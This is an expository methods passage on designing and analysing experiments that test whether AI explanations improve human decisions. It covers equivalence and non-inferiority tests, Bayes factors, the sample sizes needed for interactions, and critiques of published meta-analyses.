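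How researchers pick cases also affects the size of the effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people ten visual puzzles, with wrong AI answers on four. At that error rate, the invented explanation would raise accuracy by 2.8 points instead of 0.4. Including many errors is a sensible way to study how people respond to them, but the overall accuracy is then a poor guide to how people would do with a system that rarely fails. The paper also reports responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, but with 20 people per condition, each group made only 80 decisions on puzzles where the AI was wrong. Even if those decisions were independent, a difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

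### When the task leaves no room to improve

A large, well-analysed experiment may still use a task that can't answer the research question. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if an ideal decision-maker could have worked out the best choice from the same information. Participants therefore need to know the possible outcomes and choices, how their decisions will be scored, and enough about how the evidence relates to the outcomes to work out the best choice.

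They illustrate this with an invented study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants see the flight's details, a model's prediction and a vaguely described confidence score, and lose 50 cents for each mistake. They never learn how often flights are delayed or whether their decisions were right. With 500 participants, the researchers find that people follow wrong advice significantly more often when they see explanations, and conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But even an ideal decision-maker couldn't have calculated the chance of a delay from this information, so there is no standard by which following the advice was a mistake. Adding participants would make the estimated difference between groups more precise, but it wouldn't provide that standard.

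Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of these (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show a causal effect on accuracy even if the task is poorly specified. Haag's estimate of the added effect of explanations comes from this kind of comparison, so their criticism does not invalidate it. The criticism does weaken claims about why the effect is large or small. If explanations add little, people may be ignoring useful information, or the task may contain almost none that they could use.

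*Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a way to work out, before recruiting participants, how much an explanation could improve their accuracy. An explanation is calculated from the case and the prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who already had both would gain nothing from it. It can only help real people extract information they would otherwise miss. Their accuracy with an explanation therefore cannot exceed the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the case. If that limit is 72% on a loan task and people with AI assistance already reach 71%, an explanation can add at most one percentage point.

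The ceiling is hard to estimate for images and text, because a flexible model can memorise the examples and make the task look perfectly solvable. The paper addresses this by grouping similar cases and checking the estimate on new data. If people have information that the model lacks, the calculation must also include their own decisions.

The paper applied the method to two earlier experiments. When people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, most of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected. The explanations' measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available gain, and highlighting words raised accuracy by 10 points. A pilot without explanations could have shown which task was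 worth a full experiment.

### Incentives, placebos and preregistration

Participants also need a reason to read the explanation. Of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues assessed, 14 paid a flat fee, and only seven scored decisions by the same rule that determined participants' pay. A bonus for accuracy helps to define the task, but it may be a weak motive. At 10 cents per correct decision, an explanation that adds one percentage point of accuracy earns a participant an extra 5 cents over 50 decisions, so ignoring it may be reasonable.

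The hotel-review experiment also included a placebo explanation, which highlighted random words. It raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for real highlights, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the information in the highlights. Detecting the 3-point difference between real and random highlights takes about 11 times as many participants as detecting a 10-point difference. A placebo group can't replace the group with AI assistance alone, since a misleading placebo could make a useless explanation look good.

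The more ways a study can measure success, the more important it is to write the analysis plan before collecting data. If researchers test overall accuracy, accuracy on the model's errors, accuracy on its correct advice and accuracy in the second half of the session, they have up to a 19% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. A preregistration should name one main outcome and fix the number of decisions, the rules for excluding people and the statistical model, including how the model handles repeated decisions by the same person.

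## Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

Suppose a preregistered experiment with thousands of people finds no significant difference between AI assistance with and without explanations. As with any null result, the researchers can't conclude that the explanations made no difference, and more data would not solve this. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, points out that even a study of everyone in the world would not show an effect of exactly zero, because results vary randomly around the true value. The researchers can instead try to show that the effect is smaller than any difference that would matter.

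### Reversing the null hypothesis

An equivalence test needs a margin, δ, which is the smallest effect of interest. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least this large in one direction or the other:

effect ≤ −δ or effect ≥ δ

Rejecting the null hypothesis of an equivalence test leaves only effects between −δ and δ. Researchers therefore need evidence to claim that an effect is too small to matter. A small, noisy study tends to produce "no significant difference" in an ordinary test but no conclusion in an equivalence test.

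The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each half of the null hypothesis:

*t*(lower) = (estimate + δ) / SE

*t*(upper) = (estimate − δ) / SE

In a large sample, a *t*(lower) above 1.645 rules out a harm of δ or more at the 5% level, and a *t*(upper) below −1.645 rules out a benefit of δ or more. Equivalence requires both results, so its p-value is the larger of the two.

In an invented example, a study has 1,000 people per group, an SD of 10 percentage points and a gain of 0.5 points from explanations. The standard error is 0.45. If the team decided beforehand that only a difference of 2 points or more would matter, *t*(lower) is 5.6 and *t*(upper) is −3.4. Both one-sided tests reject a difference that large, with p = 0.0004 for equivalence. An ordinary test of the same data gives p = 0.26, which alone doesn't show that the effect is too small to matter.

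Researchers can check the 90% confidence interval instead of running the two tests. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when this interval lies inside the margin. In the example, the interval runs from −0.2 to 1.2 points, which is inside the margin of ±2.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The false-positive rate is still at most 5%. If the true effect is a benefit of δ or more, researchers can falsely claim equivalence only if the upper test gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time.

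### Setting the smallest effect of interest

Almost any non-significant result will pass an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. Researchers therefore need to justify the margin and set it before they see the data.

One good reason is cost. An explanation pays for itself if the errors it prevents cost more than the time it takes to read:

smallest worthwhile gain = cost of the explanation per decision / cost of a wrong decision

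If a loan officer paid $60 an hour takes one minute to read an explanation, the explanation costs $1 per decision. If a wrong decision costs the bank $50 on average, the explanation has to raise accuracy by 1/50, or 2 percentage points, to cover its cost. If a wrong decision costs $1,000, a gain of 0.1 points is enough. A bank that loses more by approving a bad loan than by refusing a good one should estimate the cost of each error separately. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) uses similar reasoning in a hypothetical trial of a reading app, where the school district decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 SDs wouldn't justify the licences and the teachers' time.

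The delay an explanation causes also depends on how it is presented. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens. People took longer to act with any explanation than with none, but an unstructured explanation that was always visible delayed them more than twice as much as a structured one. An explanation that causes less delay can therefore be worth including even if its benefit is smaller.

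The margin's units also matter, because few doctors could say whether a difference of 0.2 SDs is large. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, clinicians reviewed lists of suggested diagnoses and orders, and the researchers set the margin at one disagreement per patient encounter, which a doctor can judge as large or small.

Researchers with no better basis for choosing a margin often use the conventional SMD of 0.2, Cohen's "small" effect. With an SD of 10 points, that margin is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. But the SD shrinks as each person makes more decisions. On Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task, a margin of 0.2 would be 1.8 points with 50 decisions per person and 3.6 with eight, so a team could widen its margin just by collecting less data from each person. It is safer to set the margin in percentage points and convert it to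 an SMD only to calculate the sample size.

A team that analyses individual decisions with a mixed-effects model needs the margin as an odds ratio. If accuracy without explanations is 70%, a gain of 2 percentage points multiplies the odds of a correct decision by (0.72/0.28) / (0.70/0.30), or 1.10. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of comments on software changes, set its margins as odds ratios in its plan and then translated them for readers. The margin for one test came to about one more comment in a hundred for every tenfold increase in project size.

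A study also has to be large enough to reliably detect effects at the chosen threshold. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared automatic quality scores for explanations with people's ratings. They argue that a correlation below 0.30 would be of little practical use, and that their study was well powered for practically significant effects. However, they report 80% power only for correlations of 0.50 or more. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, they had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. The study could easily have missed correlations between 0.30 and 0.50, which would matter by their standard.

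### Four possible results, and where the pooled estimates fall

An ordinary test and an equivalence test can each be significant or not, which gives four possible results. The two meta-analyses contain examples of all four. The table uses a margin of ±0.2, and the 90% intervals are recalculated from the published figures.

| Result | Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
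| Non-zero, not negligible | Explained AI assistance vs no help (Haag) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| Non-zero and negligible | Added effect of explanations (Haag) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Not significant, negligible | Added effect, low-risk studies only (Haag) | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| Inconclusive | Added effect of explanations (Schemmer and colleagues) | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | −0.12 to 0.26 |

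An ordinary significance test checks whether there is any effect, while an equivalence test checks whether the effect could be large enough to matter. An effect can therefore be both non-zero and negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested what language models can report about their own computation, used equivalence tests because it had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for an ordinary test to detect effects far too small to matter.

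Haag's estimate of the added effect establishes equivalence with a margin of ±0.2 (p about 0.002). It doesn't with a margin of ±0.1 (p about 0.40), because the 90% interval extends to 0.15. If the SD is 10 points, the average effect is therefore negligible for someone who needs a gain of two points, but it may not be for someone who needs only one. The estimate by Schemmer and colleagues doesn't establish equivalence even at ±0.2, because its 90% interval extends to 0.26.

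Nobody fixed these margins before the meta-analyses, however, and anyone who has seen an interval from 0.03 to 0.15 can pick a margin that it fits. A more honest approach is to report the narrowest margin that the result would pass:

narrowest margin = |estimate| + 1.645 × SE

The smallest effect that the data rule out is about 0.15 for Haag and 0.26 for Schemmer and colleagues. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports this kind of figure instead of choosing a margin. So do Zhang and Yang (2026) in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE VERSION SHIFT*, which studies what happens when a new version of an AI model takes over the grading of research proposals. Giving both versions the same facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.060 SDs, and Zhang and Yang report that the data exclude effects of 0.143 SDs or more. They call such figures exclusion bounds. An exclusion bound doesn't show that effects below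 it are too small to matter, so it can't replace a preregistered test.

A negligible average effect also doesn't mean the effect is negligible in every setting. If true effects vary around 0.09 with an SD of 0.19, as reconstructed from Haag's figures, about a third of settings have an effect outside ±0.2. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* may describe one of them. Radiologists who looked for lung lesions in X-rays had a balanced accuracy of 83.8% when the AI assistance included explanations and 79.1% when it didn't. The estimated gain is 4.7 points, but the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 8.3, so the true gain could be below two points. A hospital that skipped explanations because the average effect is negligible might lose a real benefit.

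### How many people an equivalence test needs

If the true effect is exactly zero, the sample for 80% power is

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / δ² ≈ 17.1 / δ²

people per group. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 of an ordinary test because the estimate can now stray too far in either direction, and the 20% chance of failure has to cover both. A margin of 0.2 needs about 430 people per group, and a margin of 0.1 needs about 1,710.

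These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the explanation does nothing at all. If its true effect is 0.09, the distance to the upper margin of 0.2 is only 0.11. Almost all of the risk is now on that side, and the formula becomes

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (δ − effect)² ≈ 12.4 / 0.11²

or about 1,020 people per group. A team that recruited 430 per group would have only 48% power. With a margin of 0.1 the distance shrinks to 0.01, and the team would need about 124,000 people per group. It is hard to show that an effect is smaller than 0.1 when it is very nearly 0.1.

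Some studies are too small to establish equivalence, whatever their results. With *n* people per group, the 90% interval extends 1.645 × √(2/*n*) on either side of the estimate. For 50 people per group that is 0.33, so the interval can't fit inside ±0.2 even if the two groups have identical means. The test can succeed only with at least 136 people per group.

In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, the added effect has a standard error of about 1.95 points, so the 90% interval extends 3.2 points on either side of the estimate. On the income task, the estimated gain was 3 points and the interval runs from about −0.2 to 6.2, which rules out a gain of 7 points but not one of 5.

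Knopov and Shvai describe the same problem in research that compares methods of training AI models. In an earlier study, Knopov had trained two models with each method. The methods' average scores were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. In simulations, the test had about a 3% chance of passing with two models per method. Reaching 80% power would have taken 12 models per method even if the methods were truly identical. The failed test was therefore not evidence that the methods differed.

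### Equivalence tests in explanation experiments

Researchers in this field rarely test for equivalence. Ten searches (six of arXiv, two of PubMed and two of the wider web) found only one experiment on AI explanations with an equivalence test on people's performance. Others may well exist, since researchers can run such a test without mentioning it in the abstract.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group saw nothing else, a placebo group also saw text that only restated known facts, and a third group also saw real explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later. All three groups then did ten test cases without help. Their choices were off by an average of 2.87 years with no explanation,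 3.05 with placebos and 2.52 with real explanations.

Shymanski and colleagues set an equivalence margin of 0.5 years because errors could range from 0 to 8, and found that the placebo group and the group without explanations were equivalent (p = 0.036). But the reported statistics imply that individual scores had an SD of about one year, so the margin was about half an SD. The 90% interval is compatible with the placebos having increased people's errors by up to 0.47 years.

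The margin was also wider than the measured benefit of the real explanations, which reduced the average error by 0.35 years compared with no explanation. If an improvement of 0.35 years is worth having, a margin of 0.5 years is too wide to show that placebos are useless. The experiment also doesn't measure what explanations add to AI advice, because people had none during the test.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) has a better-designed test, although it measures preferences rather than accuracy. It tested whether safeguards such as explanations and appeals influence job seekers' choices more when a hiring AI makes more errors, and it preregistered a margin of ±0.05. As the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the influence of explanations changed by 0.010, and the 90% interval of −0.011 to 0.030 is well inside the margin. The paper also reports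 that this result narrowly fails a stricter margin of ±0.03, because the unrounded upper end of the interval is 0.0304.

Studies more often treat a large p-value as evidence of no effect than test whether the effect is too small to matter. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with AI support and then with explained AI support. The difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.34, and the paper reports it under a heading stating that explanations do not further increase accuracy. In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The earlier p-value did not rule out such a gain. An equivalence test, or just a confidence interval for the difference, would have shown which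 gains the data excluded.

### When the explanation is needed anyway

Some organisations will show explanations whether or not they improve decisions, because customers may expect a reason for a refusal or the law may require one. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* says that the European Union's AI Act requires any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning. That probably overstates the requirement, but a hospital's lawyers may still prefer a system with explanations to one without. The hospital then mainly needs to know that the explanations don't make decisions worse.

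A non-inferiority test uses only the lower of the two one-sided tests. Its null hypothesis is that the explanation lowers accuracy by δ or more, and the team rejects it if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −δ. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) notes that choosing the margin, δ, takes both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement. If the margin is zero, the test becomes an ordinary one-sided test for a benefit.

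*CrownGen* (2025) applies a stricter version of this test to the design of dental crowns. For 26 cases, experts rated crowns from an AI-assisted process and a fully manual one on a scale from 1 to 3. Before the analysis, the researchers set the margin at 0.10 points, or 5% of the scale's range. They would call the AI-assisted process non-inferior only if the lower end of the 95% interval was above −0.10. Using the 95% interval cuts the risk of a false claim from 5% to 2.5%.

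A non-inferiority test needs fewer people than an equivalence test, especially if the explanation helps a little. With a margin of 0.2 and the 5% level, 80% power takes about 310 people per group if the true effect is zero. If the true effect is 0.09, it takes only about 150, because the effect is 0.29 above the lower margin of −0.2. The same effect raises the sample for an equivalence test to 1,020 per group.

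With Haag's figures, the average explanation passes at any margin because the whole 90% interval is above zero. The estimate by Schemmer and colleagues passes at a margin of 0.2 but not at 0.1. A team worried about overreliance should set a separate margin for accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong.

### Bayes factors and intervals

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if the effect is zero. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence for an effect, and one above 10 is strong evidence. The inverse of the ratio measures the evidence for no effect.

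The hypothesis that "there is an effect" predicts nothing until the researcher adds a prior, which specifies how likely effects of different sizes are. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero with an SD of *W*. The evidence for no effect is then

√(1 + *W*²/SE²) × exp(−½ × (estimate/SE)² × *W*²/(*W*² + SE²))

The next table applies this formula to the two pooled estimates of what explanations add.

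| Prior SD (*W*) | Haag | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 in favour of an effect | 1.2 in favour of no effect |
| 0.5 | 1.3 in favour of an effect | 3.7 in favour of no effect |
| 1.0 | 1.5 in favour of no effect | 7.3 in favour of no effect |

Within each column, only the prior changes, and the conclusion changes with it. A wide prior gives most of its probability to large effects, which the data rule out, so the hypothesis of no effect fits better by comparison. With *W* = 1.0, even Haag's significant result counts slightly in favour of no effect. For explanations, a prior SD of 0.1 or 0.2 seems more sensible than 1.0, because hardly anyone expects an explanation to add a full SD to accuracy. With a prior that narrow, the 2022 data provide almost no evidence for or against an effect.

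A researcher should choose the prior in advance and also report the results under several others. *Human–AI collaboration*, an experiment in which people worked with different AI agents, tested its results under different priors and reported in its main text only key results that held up.

Another Bayesian approach is to calculate the probability that the effect lies inside the margin. If all effects are equally likely beforehand, Haag's estimate gives about a 60% probability that the average is within ±0.1. With a prior SD of 0.1, the probability is 73%. Under both priors, the probability is above 99% for ±0.2. These probabilities depend less on the prior than the Bayes factors do, but Patra and Jha stress that Bayesian results are only as reliable as the model and prior.

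Researchers who use Bayesian intervals can still make the mistake of treating an interval that includes zero as evidence of no effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to solve mazes with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. They predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance in medium and hard mazes but make no difference in easy ones, and they chose Bayesian statistics because these allow a prediction of no effect. For easy mazes, the estimated reduction was 0.16 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval from −1.68 to 2.17. They counted their prediction for easy mazes as confirmed because the interval includes zero.

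But that interval also includes 1.74, the reduction they found in hard mazes, so the data can't rule out that explanations help just as much in easy mazes. The interval for medium mazes also included zero (−0.31 to 2.08), but they counted this prediction as unconfirmed because they had predicted a reduction. If they had fixed a margin in advance, they would have judged both predictions by the same standard.

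## Testing whether explanations help under particular conditions

Haag's average of 0.09 probably includes some settings where explanations help a good deal and others where they do harm. Designers want to know in advance which kind they have, so researchers look for moderators, which are features of the task, the people or the system that change the size of an effect. For example, an explanation might help more on hard tasks, or when people find out afterwards whether their decisions were right.

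### Randomising a condition or comparing across studies

A team can test whether difficulty matters by randomly assigning each person to a hard or easy task, and to AI assistance with or without explanations. This makes four groups that otherwise differ only by chance. If explanations help clearly more on the hard task, the difference between the tasks is the likely cause.

A reviewer can instead compare published experiments that used hard tasks with ones that used easy tasks. Even if every team randomised its participants, nobody randomly assigned experiments to levels of difficulty, so the hard-task experiments may differ in other ways too. Suppose explanations add 0.30 SDs when people earn a bonus for accuracy and nothing when they don't, however hard the task is. Suppose also that four out of five hard-task experiments paid a bonus, but only one out of five easy-task experiments did.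 The average added effect will be 0.24 SDs on hard tasks and 0.06 SDs on easy ones, so difficulty will seem to matter even though the bonuses caused the difference.

The reviewer could adjust for bonuses, but only two of the ten experiments break the pattern, so the adjusted estimate would be very imprecise. A reviewer also can't adjust for something that papers don't report. Haag could not test the accuracy of the AI's predictions or participants' knowledge of AI as moderators, partly because most studies did not report them.

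Researchers can't randomise some moderators, such as whether a participant is a radiologist. They can randomise explanations separately among radiologists and students, which gives an unbiased estimate of the effect in each group. But if radiologists benefit more, the reason could be their age or their interest in the task rather than their training.

### Why interactions need more people

Statisticians call the difference between two effects an interaction. In the four-group experiment it is

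interaction = added effect on the hard task − added effect on the easy task

Suppose the experiment has *N* people in four equal groups. The average added effect compares one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error is 2/√*N* in SMD terms. The added effect on one task uses only half of the people, which raises the standard error to √(8/*N*). Subtracting one such estimate from another combines their errors:

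√(8/*N* + 8/*N*) = 4/√*N*

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many people, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. The next table shows the total sample sizes needed for 80% power when the average effect is 0.2, which takes about 790 people to detect.

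| Added effect, hard task | Added effect, easy task | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 790 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3,140 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 12,560 |

With an average effect of 0.09, an interaction of the same size takes about 15,500 people and one half as large takes about 62,000. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists the same steps for a main effect of 0.3. The required sample grows from 664 to 2,656 and then to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.15. (These totals imply a stricter standard than 80% power at the 5% level, but the ratios are the same.)

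The figure of sixteen comes from a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Gelman considers a study with 80% power to detect its main effect and an interaction half as large as that effect. The true interaction is then 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the study has about 11% power to detect it. Any statistically significant estimate would be at least 2.8 times the true size. The factor of sixteen depends on the interaction being half the size of the main effect, an assumption Gelman defends as reasonable in a 2023 follow-up.

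The required sample size also depends on the shape of the interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes moderators that reverse an effect from those that remove it or only weaken it. If explanations add 0.2 on hard tasks and subtract 0.2 on easy ones, the interaction is 0.4 and 790 people are enough to detect it, even though the average effect is zero. Weakening is much harder to detect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a team that found an effect with 100 people in two groups and now wants to show that a moderator reduces it by 70%. The team needs 800 people in four groups.

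A large experiment could detect a moderator that explained most of the disagreement between studies, but not a much weaker one. True effects of explanations seem to vary with an SD of roughly 0.19. If one yes-or-no condition accounted for all of that variation and half of all settings met it, the effect of explanations would be 0.28 where the condition held and -0.10 where it didn't. An experiment with about 870 people could detect this interaction of 0.38. A condition that explained a quarter of the variance would produce an interaction of 0.19, and detecting it would take about 3,500 people.

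A team can recruit fewer people by giving everyone both hard and easy cases, but having each person work either with or without explanations throughout. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.3 and are each as precise as before, detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes about 1,100 people instead of 3,140, although each person makes twice as many decisions. This design also prevents people from carrying over what they learned from explanations into a condition without them.

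### Whether some types of explanation work better

Haag divided the experiments by type of explanation. The last column of the table, recalculated from the published intervals, gives the chance of a significant result for each type if all three had the same true effect of 0.09.

| Type | Added effect | 95% interval | Published p | Chance of significance if the true effect is 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
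| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | <0.01 | 55% |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.62 | 14% |
| Counterfactual, including anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | 0.83 | 12% |

Only feature attribution has a significant effect, but its estimate is also by far the most precise, so it was the most likely to reach significance even if the explanation types work equally well. A test comparing the types with each other gives p = 0.49, and the gap between feature attribution and counterfactuals is 0.13, with an interval from roughly −0.12 to 0.38. These results are therefore weak grounds for designers to choose SHAP charts over counterfactuals.

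Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. This conclusion is too strong, because the interval extends to 0.38 and so includes a difference four times as large as the average benefit of explanations.

This is also a comparison across studies, so researchers may have used counterfactuals on different tasks, or with less accurate models, than feature attributions. Some teams randomly assigned people to different types of explanation within one experiment. Pooling only those direct differences would avoid the problem but leave less data. Types did differ significantly (p < 0.001) when compared with no help at all, but Haag points out that this result isn't conclusive because the AI's advice could account for it.

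Haag favours cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information is presented in a way that suits the task. A counterfactual, for instance, may help someone who is exploring how a system works but only slow down someone who has to sort comments quickly. The theory therefore predicts an interaction between explanation type and task. If the best type changes from one task to another, the difference between types reverses, and this kind of interaction takes the fewest participants to detect. A team could randomise both type and task, and state in advance which pairs should fit.

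### Whether researchers should move on from explanations

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) ran a preregistered meta-analysis of people working with AI in general. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes.

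Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 SDs (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23 SDs (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Neither result differed significantly by whether the AI explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers "de-emphasize" explanations and study other factors, such as the type of task and the division of labour.

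Synergy is a useful measure for an organisation that could let the AI decide by itself, but it doesn't measure what explanations add. In the invented loan experiment, people got 70% right with AI assistance and 71% when the AI also gave explanations. If the AI alone got 75% right, synergy would be −5 points without explanations and −4 with them, which is negative in both conditions even though explanations raised accuracy by a point.

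The moderator analysis compares results with and without explanations, but mostly across different experiments, so differences in relative skill could easily distort the comparison. Synergy averaged 0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this pattern with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, which is 4 points below the AI alone. On bird photographs, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, which is 9 points above people alone. If one research team had tested explanations on the reviews and another had tested advice without explanations on the birds, explanations would seem to lower synergy by 13 points even if they had no effect.

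Even without this problem, a non-significant moderator isn't evidence of equivalence. A supplement to the preprint of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* reports synergy of −0.25 with explanations (interval −0.43 to −0.06) and −0.21 without (−0.41 to −0.01). The p = 0.21 it gives for the estimate with explanations must be a mistake, because that interval excludes zero. The difference between the two estimates is −0.04, with an interval from about −0.31 to 0.23 if they are independent. Some experiments may have contributed to both estimates, so the true interval could differ. But the approximate interval includes Haag's 0.09, as well as benefits and harms more than twice that size.

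Vaccaro and colleagues handled another moderator, the type of task, well by testing the difference between two types directly. Combined performance fell short by 0.27 on tasks where people chose an answer and rose by 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as text or an image. The gain on creative tasks was not significant by itself (interval from −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two types was (p = 0.006).

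Their advice may still be sensible for setting priorities. Haag's more direct comparison also finds a small average benefit from explanations, while relative skill and type of task are associated with much larger differences in synergy. But the advice is too strong as a general judgment about explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves suspect that explanations interact with other features, such as the type of AI, and say they had too few studies to detect this.

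### Whether people need to learn if they were right

People who never find out whether the AI was right can't learn which explanations to distrust. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 370 effect sizes to see whether outcome feedback, which shows people the correct answer after they decide, changes the results. In the August 2026 version, the average synergy in experiments with explanations but no feedback was −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11), based on 148 effect sizes. With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), based on 24 effect sizes.

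The estimated difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, and the Bayes factor of 21 is strong evidence that feedback is associated with synergy in studies with explanations. In studies without explanations, the Bayes factor is 0.59, which is weak evidence against that association. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when people can learn from feedback.

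That conclusion requires the two associations to differ, and the article reports no direct test of the difference. With a Bayes factor of 0.59, it is still quite possible that there is an association when participants see no explanations.

None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Only four of the ten studies that gave feedback included explanations. Those four include experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that people and the AI were about equally accurate on Bansal's tasks, which used reviews and law-school questions. Synergy should be easier to achieve on such tasks than on ones where the AI is far better, with or without feedback. Neither Alufaisan's nor Bansal's team found that explanations significantly improved performance over AI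 assistance alone, so any positive synergy in their experiments can't confidently be attributed to explanations.

Berger and colleagues checked for confounding by adding Vaccaro and colleagues' moderators to the analysis one at a time. The direction of the result stayed the same in all 12 models. This is somewhat reassuring, but the size of the result could still change, and adjusting for one moderator at a time doesn't remove the influence of several that occur together. The crucial group also has only four studies, which is too few for any statistical adjustment to help much.

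They accept that their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. The idea is plausible enough to justify such an experiment, and few teams have studied it. In a survey they cite, only 6 of 124 studies on AI-assisted decisions offered outcome feedback. A suitable experiment would randomise explanations and feedback independently, giving four groups. If explanations improve performance by 0.2 standard deviations with feedback and not at all without it, about 3,140 people in total would give 80% power to detect that difference. The team should plan to analyse later decisions separately, since people need time to learn from feedback.

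### Hard mazes and explanations that are easy to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues created the conditions they wanted to study. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the risk of trusting it, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. It won't help if the task is already easy without it, or if following the explanation takes as long as doing the task.

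They tested this with mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Participants had to pick the correct exit from four, with advice from a simulated AI that was correct 80% of the time. The usual explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the error. The five studies had 731 participants in total, some of whose data appear in more than one study. The effects in the table are on the statistical model's scale, which appears to be log-odds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

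| Study | What varied | People | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice with or without a highlighted path, at three maze sizes | 340 | Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes by 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76), with no clear reduction in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | Highlighted path or the same path in words ("left, up, right") | 340, of whom 170 were new | Overreliance was 1.63 lower with highlights in both medium mazes (0.56 to 2.78) and hard ones (0.69 to 2.57) |
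| 3 | How obvious the explanation made an error | 286, of whom 31 were new | No overreliance among 15 people whose highlights changed colour after crossing a wall |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct hard maze, with or without highlights | 114 | Highlights reduced overreliance by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) and the larger bonus by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 5 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | People gave up more for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlights than for words |

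A reduction of 1.74 in log-odds divides the odds of following wrong advice by nearly six. In an exploratory analysis, highlights also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes. The fourth study repeated the main result with new participants, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. These findings are good evidence that an explanation can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation exposes the AI's errors.

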